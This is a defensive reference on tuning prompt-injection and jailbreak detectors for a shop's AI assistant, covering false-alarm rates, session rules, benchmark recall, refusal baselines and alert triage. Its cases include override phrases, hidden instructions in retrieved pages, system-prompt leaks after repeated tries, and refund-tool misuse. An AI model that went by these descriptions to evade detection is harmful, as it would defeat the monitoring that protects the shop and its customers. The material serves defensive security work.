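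Alshammari and Alsaleh also compare the 162 attacks that only their anomaly detector found with a month of false alerts. But those 162 came from a test set of 900 attacks, about three times as many as the shop receives in a month. Each day, the detector would find 1.8 more attacks there and raise about 400 more false alerts, or more than 200 for each additional attack.

They expect tuning to bring the false positive rate down to between 5% and 7% within 30 days, which would still leave the shop with 500 to 700 false alerts a day. They also treat a rate below 5% as a sign that the system may be suppressing too much, so a shop that followed this advice would loosen its thresholds when the alerts were becoming manageable.

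### Requiring two flags in a session

Grouping requests by session can remove most of these alerts. Suppose a detector flags 1% of harmless requests, and one flag in a session doesn't make another more likely. The chance that a harmless session of five requests gets at least two flags is

1 − (1 − f)⁵ − 5f(1 − f)⁴

For f = 1%, the formula gives 0.098%. A rule that requires two flags would therefore raise about 2 false alerts a day from the shop's 1,998 harmless sessions, compared with about 100 if every flagged request raised an alert. If the shop merged flags from the same session into one alert but didn't require a second flag, it would still get about 98. For small f, the formula is close to 10f², so halving the false positive rate cuts the false session alerts to about a quarter.

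The detector gets several chances to catch an attacker who keeps trying. If it catches 54% of attempts, as the Riyadh keyword filter did, an attacker who tries five times will be flagged at least twice 86% of the time. The two-flag rule would then catch an average of 1.7 of the shop's two daily attack sessions, with a precision of about 47%, compared with about 5% for alerting on every flagged request.

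The keyword filter flagged 3% of the harmless prompts in its test. At that rate, the two-flag rule would raise about 17 false alerts a day instead of 2.

In real traffic, flags tend to cluster because some legitimate users write in a way that repeatedly triggers the detector. If ten of the day's sessions belonged to such users and the detector flagged half of their requests, about 81% of those sessions would get two or more flags, adding about 8 false alerts a day. Precision would fall from 47% to 15%. The false positive rate for single requests would rise only from 1% to about 1.2%, so the problem would be hard to detect by testing single requests.

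Attackers' requests aren't independent either. If someone disguises five requests the same way and the detector doesn't recognise the disguise, it misses all five. In the extreme case, the detector flags either all of an attacker's requests or none, and the rule catches 54% of attack sessions instead of 86%. To get a realistic count of false alerts, the shop can run the rule over a few weeks of its own logs, keeping each session intact, and have someone review the sessions the rule selects.

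A two-flag rule misses anyone who tries only once, so the shop still needs an alert for single requests, with a threshold high enough to keep the false positive rate very low.

### Recall at very low false positive rates

Few detectors have useful recall at such a threshold. Jacob and colleagues designed PromptShield to address this. Classifiers normally choose the label with the higher score, which treats a false alarm and a missed attack as equally bad. Since almost all real inputs are harmless, they instead fixed the false positive rate they would accept and then measured how many attacks the detector still caught.

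At the shop, the recall figures given earlier for the largest version of the detector translate into the following daily workload.

| False positive rate | Attempts caught, of 10 | False alerts | Precision | Review time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 100 | 9% | 27 hours |
| 0.5% | 8.8 | 50 | 15% | 15 hours |
| 0.1% | 6.5 | 10 | 40% | 4 hours |
| 0.05% | 4.8 | 5 | 49% | 2.4 hours |

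As the setting rises, each additional attempt caught brings more false alerts. Raising it from 0.05% to 0.1% adds about 3 false alerts per additional attempt caught. That number rises to about 18 between 0.1% and 0.5%, and to about 71 between 0.5% and 1%. With one analyst available for half a shift, the shop could handle the alerts at the 0.1% setting but not at the 0.5% one.

These figures come from benchmark data on indirect injection, so they may not hold for customers who try to override the assistant's rules themselves.

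Most older detectors did far worse. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the best of them, Meta's PromptGuard, caught 9.4% of the attacks. A common summary figure, the area under the curve (AUC), is a poor guide here. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, so it reflects performance at every threshold, including unusable ones. PromptGuard had a higher AUC than a rival called InjecGuard (0.874 versus 0.765), but it caught fewer attacks at a false positive rate of 1% (12.8% versus 20.4%).

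A threshold chosen on one kind of text can also give a different false positive rate on another. Jacob and colleagues trained one version of PromptShield without any chat messages and set its threshold for a false positive rate of 0.05% on text from applications. That version flagged 0.32% of chat messages. At the shop, this would mean 32 false alerts a day instead of the expected 5. The version trained on both kinds of text flagged 0.06% of chat messages.

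Small tests cannot establish rates this low. *Passing the Test You Trained On* also reports recall at a fixed false positive rate, for the same reason as PromptShield, but goes no lower than 1%. One of its harmless sets has 339 tool outputs, so a single false alarm gives a rate of 0.3%. To be about 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a team needs roughly 3,000 harmless examples with no false alarms. The shop handles that many requests in a morning. To measure the rate on them, staff would only have to read the requests that the detector flagged. They could count the rest as harmless, because nearly all of them are and a few missed attempts would hardly change the total.

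### Flag rates on real traffic

Anthropic has published flag rates for classifiers it ran on traffic to its Claude models. These classifiers screen for help with weapons and do not cover the rules of a particular business.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes several versions of its classifiers. The prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking it. It would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A later version for the same subjects had a false positive rate of about 1.74%. Another, for chemical weapons only, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000.

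*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system. A linear probe, a classifier that needs very little compute, checks every exchange using the model's internal activations during generation. The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a second classifier built on a small Claude model, and the system combines the two scores. In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in shadow mode, recording its decisions without enforcing them. The probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries.

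| Classifier | Subject | Share flagged | The same share of 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | about 44% | 4,400 |
| 2025 improved version | The same | about 1.74% | 174 |
| 2025 chemical version | Chemical weapons | 0.38% (added refusals) | 38 |
| 2026 two-stage system | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 0.05% | 5 |

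The 0.05% includes any real attempts that the system caught, so the false positive rate may be lower and can hardly be higher. The figure doesn't measure recall, because nobody knows how many attempts the system missed. The evidence on missed attempts comes from hired attackers, who made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but this overstates the improvement. The older figure is for a different policy and counts conversations, each of which can contain several queries. Their table lists 0.073% for the previous generation of classifiers, and 0.038% and 0.036% for two intermediate systems, both lower than the final one. The final system's clearer advantages are that it uses less computing power and did better against the hired attackers.

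The shop can borrow the two-stage design but shouldn't expect the same flag rate. Few people who chat with Claude write anything resembling a request for nerve gas, but many of the shop's honest customers ask for refunds, and some argue about the 30-day limit. A first stage that flagged 5.5% of the shop's requests would pass on 550 a day. To reduce that to 5 a day, the second stage would have to clear 99% of them.

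The shop should also measure the flag rate after setting the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, one flagged 0.073% and the other 0.038%.

### How common real attempts are

There is little published evidence on the base rate. Axelsson assumed one and noted that figures for real intrusion attempts were difficult to get. Shire and Kim call 999 harmless requests for each attack "realistic" without citing a measurement, and Jacob and colleagues say only that attacks are very rare. The shop's figure of 10 in 10,000 is also an assumption.

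Precision depends heavily on this unknown base rate. With a recall of 0.81 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the shop's precision would be 7% with one attempt a day, 45% with ten and 89% with a hundred. In all three cases, there would be about ten false alerts a day. A team that doesn't know its base rate can therefore plan its staffing around false alerts, but it can't predict what share of alerts will be real. If a working jailbreak spreads on social media, precision can rise sharply for a week without any change to the detector.

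Estimating the base rate from a random sample means reading many requests. If 0.1% of requests are attempts, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. The total number of flags doesn't help much in estimating it either. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector raises about 100 false alerts a day, so misjudging that rate by a tenth changes the total by about ten, as much as ten real attempts would.

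Closed cases give a more useful figure for the base rate. If analysts confirm an average of eight attempts a day, the base rate is at least 0.08%. Dividing eight by the detector's recall gives an estimate of the daily total, but only if the team has measured recall on attacks like the ones it receives.

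## What causes false alarms and how to tune the rules

Most false alarms come from a few kinds of text and behaviour, but a false positive rate doesn't show which ones because it is an average over all harmless requests. Analysts can find out which kinds take up most of their time by noting the cause of every alert they close.

| Cause | Harmless example at the shop | Type of alert |
|---|---|---|
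| Trigger words | "Can I ignore the descaling light on my kettle?" | False positive |
| Code | A customer pastes the error log of a smart kettle | False positive |
| Quoted attack | A customer pastes a scam message containing an injection and asks if the shop sent it | Depends on the rule |
| Fiction | A customer wants a gift note from a robot that has broken free of its rules | False positive |
| Strict policy | A customer swears about a late parcel and sets off the profanity filter | Benign trigger |
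| Language | A customer asks about a refund in Polish, which the classifier has rarely seen | False positive |
| Automated retry | The chat window resends a flagged message after a timeout | False positive |
| Approved test | A tester tries to get a refund on a dummy order | Benign trigger |

This customer is asking for help, so the scam message is a false positive for a rule meant to detect customers attacking the assistant. It is a benign trigger for a rule meant to detect hostile text reaching the model. The profanity filter also did what its policy requires, although swearing is unrelated to bypassing.

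When approved tests keep setting off a rule, the team should identify the tests rather than loosen the rule. The rule is supposed to match them, so loosening it lowers recall without making it more accurate.

### Trigger words

Many classifiers learn a shortcut from single words such as "ignore" to the verdict "attack". Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test set called NotInject to measure this. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless prompts, and calculated for each word w

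Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w)

R_b is the word's rank in the harmless collection and R_m is its rank among the attacks. The most frequent word has rank 1, so a large difference means the word is common in attacks and rare elsewhere. A language model and three human reviewers removed unsuitable words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, with equal numbers containing one, two and three trigger words.

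| Detector | NotInject sentences flagged | Other harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's PromptGuard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

PromptGuard flagged all but three of the 339 harmless sentences in NotInject. Llama Guard 3 flagged only one, but it also missed most of the attacks, so a good score on NotInject can simply mean that a detector rarely flags anything.

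InjecGuard is Li and Liu's own classifier. They trained it in the usual way, then fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the classifier flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences using combinations of these tokens, added the sentences to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch. The retrained classifier flagged 12.7% of NotInject sentences, down from 35.7%, and caught 77.4% of attacks, up slightly from 76.0%. An older method of removing shortcuts reduced false alarms almost as much but caught only 65.5% of attacks. The classifier is now called PIGuard, the name used in the published version of the paper (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *PIGuard*).

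The improvement may be smaller on real messages. Li and Liu did not train InjecGuard on NotInject, but GPT-4o-mini wrote both the test sentences and the 1,000 training sentences, apparently from the same prompt. InjecGuard wrongly flagged 14.3% of other harmless prompts, which was no better than ProtectAI's classifier. At that rate, the shop would get about 1,400 false alerts a day.

Newer guard models react less to trigger words, but false alarms can still increase with the number of trigger words in a message. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the Granite model flagged 1.8% of the NotInject sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Long messages are more likely to contain several trigger words.

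### Code, database records and quoted attacks

A classifier can rate the outputs of an application's own tools as more suspicious than anything a customer writes. *Passing the Test You Trained On* replayed the tool calls of two simulated customer service assistants, one for a retailer and one for an airline. The replay contained no attacks, so every output was harmless, but the classifier PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the retailer's outputs and 11.0% of the airline's. If the applications had dropped every flagged output, 60% of the retail tasks and 21% of the airline tasks would have failed. One flagged output only confirmed a password change, and PIGuard gave it the highest possible score.

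The format of the records causes some of the false alarms. Removing the field names and leaving only the values cut PIGuard's false positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, and PIGuard still caught about three quarters of the injections. Results on ordinary prose don't predict these false alarms. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of harmless web pages but 66.9% of the retail and airline outputs.

A guardrail can get a favourable review and still raise many false alarms. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* found PIGuard effective against injections in emails, with 96% recall and 79% precision. The test had about as many harmless prompts as attacks, so these figures imply that PIGuard flagged about a quarter of the harmless ones. Its developers had also trained it on 1,116 inputs from the benchmark that supplied the attacks, according to *Passing the Test You Trained On*.

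*Detection Isn't the Hard Part*, by Dingeto, describes false alarms from a classifier at StackOne, which sells connectors between AI agents and business software. The harmless text that set it off included a field called "restrictAbsenceEdit" and a label that read "Delete Test Field". The company reports that the share of harmless records flagged fell from about 7% to 1.7% after it retrained the classifier on harmless examples that resembled its false alarms. Adding a small filter that skips identifiers, timestamps and similar fields lowered the share to about 0.2%.

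These are the vendor's own figures, from 940 records. A rate of 0.2% is about two records, so the true rate could be as high as 0.8%. Dingeto gives no detection rate, so the number of missed attacks is unknown. The filter doesn't check about 45% of the fields and would miss an instruction in any of them.

Harmless discussion of attacks causes false alarms that are harder to eliminate. Shire and Kim took 872 harmless prompts about security, system prompts and similar subjects from public collections. Their best classifier flagged 31% of these, and 48% of another 600 harmless prompts that they had written to be difficult, including some fiction and role-play. Adding similar harmless prompts to the training data almost eliminated the errors on the 600, but the rate on the public prompts stayed far above their 10% target. Training on synthetic examples may therefore fix the errors on synthetic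 tests but leave many of those that real users cause.

### Strict settings, languages and retries

Some false alarms come from a setting the operator chose. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compared the guardrails of three cloud platforms in early 2025, with every filter at its strictest level. Unit 42 did not name the platforms, and it is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells competing products. The test prompts included 1,000 harmless ones, such as encyclopedia questions, mathematics, requests for images and Python code to review.

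| Platform | Code review | Mathematics | General knowledge | Images | Total blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 25 | 95 | 6 | 5 | 131 |

Code review was the only category that caused errors on all three platforms. Platform 3 blocked more than 20 times as many harmless prompts as Platform 2, yet both stopped about nine in ten attacks. Platform 1 stopped only about half. Platform 3's strictness therefore added very little detection. Unit 42 didn't test milder settings, so we can't tell from its results how many of the 131 errors a milder setting would have avoided. The totals also don't predict a shop's own error rate, because its customers rarely ask for help with algebra.

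There is less evidence about how language affects false alarms. A classifier trained mostly on English may flag harmless Polish messages because its training data contained few of them. Dingeto added harmless text in several languages to prevent such errors but doesn't report rates for each language, and Shire and Kim tested only English. The shop can compare flag rates by language in its own logs. If it flags 1% of messages overall but 5% of those in Polish, it should have a Polish speaker read the flagged ones. Raising the threshold for Polish would be risky, because attackers could write in Polish to avoid being flagged.

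Automated retries mainly affect rules that count flags. If the application resends 2% of requests after a timeout, two of the 100 harmless requests flagged each day at a 1% false positive rate will be flagged twice. This would add two false alerts a day to the two that the two-flag rule already produces. The application should give each retry the original request's ID so that the SIEM counts the message only once. Repeated attempts by a person will still count separately, because sending the same text again creates a new ID.

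Approved tests can cause false alarms when nobody tells the SOC about them. An analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that his team had investigated a surge of unusual network traffic that the networking team couldn't explain. It came from a new security tool that someone had installed without telling the analysts. A shared calendar of tests, with the accounts and hours involved, would have saved them the work.

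### What false alarms do to analysts

The 99% in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' study, *99% False Positives*, is one lead analyst's estimate, which the researchers didn't check against a record of closed alerts. They attribute most of it to benign triggers, but their evidence is largely a comment from an analyst at another company that benign triggers were very common. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often security tools make mistakes.

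The researchers' separate survey of 20 practitioners found a wider range. One respondent reported finding one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, while another reported 50 in every 200. Fourteen of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. An earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues found that SOC staff did not regard false positives as a significant problem. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the findings may differ partly because the term "false positive" is vague.

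Analysts in the interviews described losing trust in tools that produce poor alerts. One said he could not have "high respect" for a tool that doesn't explain its alarms. Another said that without the underlying data he couldn't confirm whether anything bad had happened. Some analysts at companies that monitor other organisations' networks felt pressure to report every suspicion, partly for fear of fines, which passes the false alarms on to the customer. Distrust also makes SOCs reluctant to let a tool act on its own. Before the 2013 theft, Target's security staff had turned off a feature that could have deleted the malware automatically.

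The study didn't measure how many attacks analysts miss because of false alarms. The SOCs it covered were mostly British and in the security industry, and their tools monitored networks rather than chats. Analysts' distrust of unexplained alerts probably still carries over to classifier scores.

### Tuning without losing real attempts

Tuning should start with a test set of harmless text from the shop's own traffic, because false alarm rates can vary widely by subject. One of Shire and Kim's classifiers flagged 25% of harmless legal texts but only 0.2% of harmless medical ones, though the legal figure varied widely between training runs. The shop can collect tool outputs by running lookups on dummy orders, as *Passing the Test You Trained On* did with its simulated assistants. It should also add past false alarms to the set and hold some of the set back to check the tuned rules.

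Chat messages need more care, because 3,000 of them will contain about three real attempts. If the shop sets a threshold that only 0.1% of the messages exceed, that is also three messages, and they may be the real attempts. The threshold could therefore be just below the scores of the attacks it was meant to detect, or even above some of them. Somebody has to read the highest-scoring messages and remove the attempts before anyone sets a threshold.

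A team can also train a detector on text similar to what its own application handles. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) generated such examples and report that training on them greatly reduced both false alarms and missed attacks on their own test data. Most other remedies for false alarms cause the detector to miss some more attacks.

**Separate thresholds.** When one application causes false alarms, raising the threshold for every application means missing more attempts in all of them. Setting a separate threshold for each application and type of text limits the loss, but it can still be severe. On one of the simulated assistants, PIGuard caught about three quarters of the injections at its default threshold, but only 2.1% at a threshold high enough that it flagged only 1% of harmless outputs. Higher thresholds also don't solve the problem of quoted attacks. Shire and Kim tried every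 threshold on their own classifiers and found none that kept accuracy high on ordinary test data and the false positive rate at 10% or less on the public security prompts.

**Exceptions.** Suppose the shop sells a board game called Jailbreak, and every question about it sets off a phrase rule. If the shop exempts all messages that mention the game, anyone can avoid the rule by mentioning it. A safer exception removes the product name from a copy of the text before the rule runs, so the rule still checks everything else. The "drop table" sales described earlier posed a similar problem, because the analysts couldn't turn off an alarm that also detected real attacks.

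Each exception should name the rule it affects, the reason for it, the person responsible for it and an expiry date. An exception for a penetration test might cover two accounts for one week. Without an expiry date, a tester's account could stay exempt for years, and an attacker who took it over could target the assistant unnoticed. The SIEM should mark exempted events and keep them so analysts can search them later.

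**Grouping.** If 40 customers paste the same scam message, one alert listing all 40 is enough. But an analyst may read two or three, close the group and miss a customer who added their own instruction. The shop should group only messages that are identical apart from names and order numbers, and keep any session with an unusual tool call separate.

**A slower second check** can follow a fast classifier, either by having a language model review what the classifier flags or by checking the assistant's answer. Based on the PromptShield figures given earlier, a classifier with a 1% false positive rate would give the shop 9.5 caught attempts and 100 false alerts a day. If a second check kept 90% of the real attempts and 10% of the false alerts, 8.6 attempts and 10 false alerts would remain. Raising the classifier's threshold until it produced only 10 false alerts would catch just 6.5 attempts.

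The 90% is an assumption, and the two checks may make the same mistakes. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), a system that included a check of the model's behaviour still flagged 5.7% of harmless retrieved texts, mostly ones with instruction-like language, such as technical documentation. A second check can also miss whole types of attack. One language model tested in *Passing the Test You Trained On* caught only 1% of injections that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. The paper notes that the model's prompt asked about actions, which may explain part of this. The shop should therefore move alerts that a second check rejects to a low-priority list and read a sample of them instead of deleting them.

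Speed matters less when the second check covers only flagged messages. GPT-4o took about eight seconds per text in Li and Liu's test, compared with 15 milliseconds for InjecGuard. Checking 100 flagged messages a day with GPT-4o would take about 13 minutes.

The shop can run a new rule for a few weeks without letting it block anything, and record which messages it would have blocked. The assistant still answers those messages, so analysts can read the answers too. Real attempts that only the new rule would have stopped will get through during the trial, so existing blocks should stay on. The trial should include a busy period, such as a sale, because customers then ask different questions.

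### When a new model refuses more often

A model learns during training when to refuse, so a new version can respond differently to the same customers. For example, it may decline to discuss a kettle's wiring when the old version would answer. Unit 42 used the same model on all three platforms so that such differences would not affect its comparison.

A small rise in the refusal rate can cause many more false alerts from rules that count refusals. Suppose the shop alerts on three refusals in a session of five requests, and refusals are independent. If the model refuses 2% of harmless requests, about one harmless session a week triggers the rule. If a new model refuses 4%, more than one a day does. Doubling the refusal rate increases false alerts about eightfold because the rule requires three refusals in the same session.

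The measured refusal rate can also change when the actual rate hasn't. If the new model words its refusals differently, a phrase match may miss them, and the alerts will stop even though the model is still refusing attackers. An unexpected fall in the measured rate therefore needs checking as much as a rise.

Before switching, the shop can send both versions the same few thousand harmless requests and the same set of test attacks, and have someone read a sample of the answers to check that the refusal flag is accurate. It should keep a separate baseline for each model version and system prompt. If it raises the threshold from three refusals to four while it waits for new data, it will miss attackers who stop after three, so it should set a date for reviewing the change.

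### Estimating what the detector misses

Closed alerts can show how many false alarms a rule produces, but they can't show what it missed. To find out, somebody has to read requests that nothing flagged. Suppose the shop reads a random sample of 3,000 and finds no attempts. If a share p of all unflagged requests were attempts, the chance of such a result would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the shop can be about 95% confident that the true share is no higher. But 0.1% of its roughly 10,000 unflagged requests a day would still be 10 missed attempts. If analysts confirm eight attempts a day from alerts, recall could be from 44% to 100%.

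Reading 3,000 requests at 20 seconds each takes about 17 hours. To lower the limit to one missed attempt a day, the shop would have to read 30,000 and find none. The calculation assumes the requests are independent, so they should come from different sessions. If the shop reads 600 whole sessions of five requests and finds nothing, the limit is 0.5% of sessions, or 10 attack sessions a day.

Targeted samples find missed attempts faster. The shop can read messages that scored just below the threshold, sessions with several refusals but no flags, and refunds that went to someone other than the order's owner. If it reads all of these from one week and finds seven missed attempts, it missed an average of at least one a day. It can't apply that rate to the rest of its traffic, because it chose these cases for being suspicious.

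If two kinds of rule work independently, the overlap between their results can be used to estimate how many attempts both missed. Suppose in a month, rules about wording find 200 real attempts, rules about tool calls find 60, and 45 attempts appear in both lists. The wording rules found 45 of the 60 attempts on the tool-call list, or 75%, so their 200 attempts suggest a total of about 267. The two lists contain 215 different attempts, so both kinds of rule missed about 52. The real number missed is probably higher, because clumsy attempts are easier for both kinds of rule to find.

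In a seeded test, staff measure recall directly by sending known attempts from marked accounts and counting how many raise an alert. If 80 of 100 do, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 71% to 87%. This estimate applies only to attacks like the ones sent, so a poor choice of test attacks can make a weak detector look excellent. At a false positive rate of 1%, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in one benchmark and 2.1% in another.

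The seeds should therefore appear where real attacks would, including chat messages, reviews and product names. *Passing the Test You Trained On* labels results reliably by making the same tool calls with and without planted text and counting an output as injected only if it changed. The shop can do this on a test copy of its catalogue. It should include some attacks that nobody used for tuning, and let its testers reword the ones that fail, as a real attacker would. Alongside the recall, it should also record how many tries a tester needs to get an attack through without an alert.

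## Deciding which alerts to look at first

Even well-tuned rules can leave an analyst with several alerts at once. If the analyst first reads an alert about a customer who swore at the assistant, a thief may have time to spend a wrongly issued refund. Most products assign each alert a severity to suggest an order, and Microsoft advises analysts to start with the highest.

### The severities that products assign

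| Product | What the alert reports | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Jailbreak attempt, blocked | Medium |
| | Jailbreak attempt, not blocked | Medium |
| | Instructions in invisible characters | High |
| | Connection through Tor | High |
| | Credentials in an answer | Medium |
| | Reconnaissance, such as questions about the system prompt | Low |
| | Unusual tool call | Low |
| Elastic | Repeated guardrail violations by one user | Medium (47) |
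| | Several violations in one blocked request | Low (21) |
| | Repeated calls without a guardrail | Medium (47) |
| | Repeated attempts to use denied models | High (73) |
| | Repeated validation errors | High (73) |

According to Microsoft's *Understand security alerts*, an alert's severity mostly reflects how sure Defender is of its finding and of malicious intent. This may be why blocked and unblocked jailbreak attempts get the same rating, since blocking a message doesn't make it less likely that someone was attacking. But the rating fits poorly with Microsoft's definition of "low", which covers blocked attacks. Microsoft adds that Defender doesn't usually report blocked attacks.

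Microsoft's sources also give different severities for invisible characters. The current alert list rates them high, while anas_hadidi rated them medium in December 2025. Either the rating has changed or one source is wrong, so a team should go by the severity on the alert itself.

Elastic's scores are less precise than they look. In Elastic's *Common rule settings*, the low band ends at 21, the medium band at 47 and the high band at 73. When a rule's author picks a severity, the score changes to a default, and all five rules in the table have the top score of their band. A score of 73 therefore means "high" and doesn't estimate a probability or a cost. In the Elastic forum thread *How do elastic Apply Severity to pre-built rules?*, Oliver2 asked how the company chooses severities. The person who replied said they come partly from the author's interpretation and expertise, and knew of no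 document that maps types of attack to scores.

Datadog gives more weight to the outcome. It rates repeated blocked attempts to extract data as low severity, or medium if they involve indirect injection (*Data exfiltration attempts*). It rates an unblocked attempt as high, or critical if it involves personal data or credentials (*Data exfiltration successful*). Datadog calls unblocked attempts "confirmed security incidents", which is too strong, because the rule checks only that the guardrail recognised an attempt and didn't block it, and the model may still have refused.

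### What a default severity leaves out

A supplier gives each type of alert the same default severity for every customer, without knowing what each customer's application can do. An unusual tool call deserves a low rating if the assistant can only look up the weather, but at the shop it could mean that the assistant has paid somebody. In the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C advises designers to judge the impact of an injection by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the application's tools. A default rating can't reflect that judgement, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends that organisations define their own severity criteria for AI incidents.

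A default can also be wrong for some deployments. At the shop, a connection to the model through Tor probably means a stolen key, so "high" is correct. If a company's staff connect to a model directly from home, the same alert may come from an employee who uses Tor for privacy.

Elastic rates validation errors above repeated guardrail violations. At the shop, these errors mostly come from developers' mistakes, so they may be urgent for developers but help little in finding customers trying to get around the rules.

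### Four questions

The following ordering is this reference's own synthesis. It is not a published standard, and nobody has tested it on a live queue.

Alerts for attempts that led to a refund, a disclosed address or a leaked instruction rank above alerts for attempts that achieved nothing, however alarming the wording of the prompt. If the logs don't show what happened, the analyst should treat the outcome as unknown and not assume that the attempt failed.

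**The size of the possible loss depends on what the application can reach.** The shop's assistant can issue refunds and read customers' addresses, so a successful bypass there matters more than one in an assistant that only gives opening hours. It also matters whether the shop can undo the damage. The shop can freeze a store credit before someone spends it, so a quick response to an alert about a recent refund can prevent the loss.

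An alert is more urgent if the behaviour behind it persists or adapts. Someone who rewords a message after each block is learning what the guardrail lets through, and the next attempt may work. An exact repeat is weaker evidence of a deliberate bypass because it may come from an impatient customer or an automatic retry. A planted instruction also persists, since every customer who asks about the affected product may trigger it.

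**Who or what is behind it?** The source may be a customer, the author of a review, someone using a stolen key or an approved tester. The source often affects how to respond to an alert more than where the alert ranks. An approved test is the exception, and it goes to the bottom of the queue once someone has confirmed it.

The first question matters most, and the other three mainly help rank alerts that have the same answer to it. Adding up points for all four would be a mistake because it could rank a persistent attacker who got nothing above a less persistent one who got a refund.

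### A queue of five alerts

Suppose five alerts are waiting at the shop. The last two columns show roughly what each would get from the standard rules above, if both products monitored the assistant and Elastic's logs contained the customers' pseudonyms.

| Place | Alert | Microsoft | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A refund call on another customer's order, with no flagged prompt | Low or no alert | No alert |
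| 2 | Fourteen blocked tries, then an answer containing system prompt text | Medium for the tries, low for the leak | Medium |
| 3 | Hidden instructions in a retrieved page, with no action taken | High if the characters are invisible | No alert |
| 4 | One blocked override phrase | Medium | No alert, or low if it violated several policies |
| 5 | Forty flags from an approved test | Mostly medium | Medium |

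**The refund** comes first because money has moved and the assistant has read somebody else's order. The evidence is strong, since the alert compares the order's owner with the signed-in customer instead of classifying the wording. The customer may be innocent, as in the earlier case of the cracked kettle, where a gift or a mistyped number could explain the mismatch. But freezing the credit is quick and easy to reverse, while waiting could let a thief spend it.

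**The prompt leak** is also a successful bypass, and the user behind it has been persistent. It comes second because the shop's system prompt contains rules but no passwords, and a faster response can't take back text the user has already read. The analyst should still look at it before the afternoon, because the user now knows the assistant's restrictions and may try the refund tool next. If the prompt had contained a working access key, or if a refund had followed the leak, this alert would come first.

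The hidden instructions have done nothing so far, but the page is still in the shop's search results. The next customer will word the question differently, and the model may then follow the instructions without any further action by the attacker. The shop can end the danger by removing the page. If it describes the shop's best-selling kettle, the shop should remove the page before dealing with the prompt leak, because hundreds of customers may load it in the next hour.

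**The blocked override phrase** doesn't need immediate review. The guardrail stopped the message before it reached the model, the user hasn't tried again, and the phrase may have been an innocent "ignore my previous message". The shop should keep the record so that it counts if the same account triggers another rule.

**The approved test** has the lowest priority, even though it has the most flags. Someone, or a SIEM rule, first has to check that the accounts and times match the test calendar. Any flag that doesn't match goes back into the queue and is ranked separately. If one of the forty attempts worked, the developers need to know, even though no attacker has gained anything.

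Sorting by Microsoft's severities would almost reverse this order. The hidden instructions would come first, followed by up to 55 medium alerts from the test, the blocked attempts and the single override phrase. At 15 minutes per alert, an analyst would need about 14 hours to reach the refund, if it had an alert. Microsoft can combine related alerts into one incident, which would shorten the wait but wouldn't move the refund up the queue. A test can even come first in the queue, because Microsoft's training workshop includes a simulated phishing link and phishing alerts are rated high.

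The shop can set its own alert priorities in the SIEM. Elastic lets a rule take its severity from a field in the logged event. The application could log whether an order belongs to the customer, and the rule could mark every mismatch as critical. Elastic doesn't support this for event correlation rules, so a rule that detects a sequence, such as probing followed by a failed refund call, has a fixed severity. In Datadog, a team can set the severity of its own rules and lower it outside production. This lowers the severity of alerts from tests on a separate copy of the assistant, but not from tests on the live one.

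### Whether a blocked attempt deserves an alert

Security teams disagree about blocked attempts, and some treat them as an early warning. Microsoft argues for turning on Sentinel's rules for AI services because attackers could otherwise probe for jailbreaks without triggering an alert. The NCSC argues for watching failed tool calls for the same reason, and Computer Weekly, reporting on the NCSC's argument, calls such live monitoring essential.

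Others treat most blocked attempts as low priority and only store and count them. Datadog notes that one toxic prompt might not signal an attack, but a pattern of them is worth monitoring. Its rule for blocked exfiltration attempts fires only when several occur within a short time.

The NCSC's argument is stronger for failed tool calls than for blocked prompts. When the shop's refund tool rejects a call, the message has already passed the guardrail and led the model to make that call, so only the tool's own check stopped the attack. A message that the guardrail blocks never reaches the model, and it may have come from a customer who innocently used a phrase that the guardrail blocks.

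The size and openness of the application also matter. Anyone can type into a public assistant, and a detector with a 1% false positive rate would give the shop about 100 false flags a day. Alerting on every flag would take up most of the analysts' time. It would also let an attacker hide a subtler attempt among hundreds of obvious ones sent from throwaway accounts. Elastic's rules create at most 100 alerts per run by default, so some alerts might not appear during a flood.

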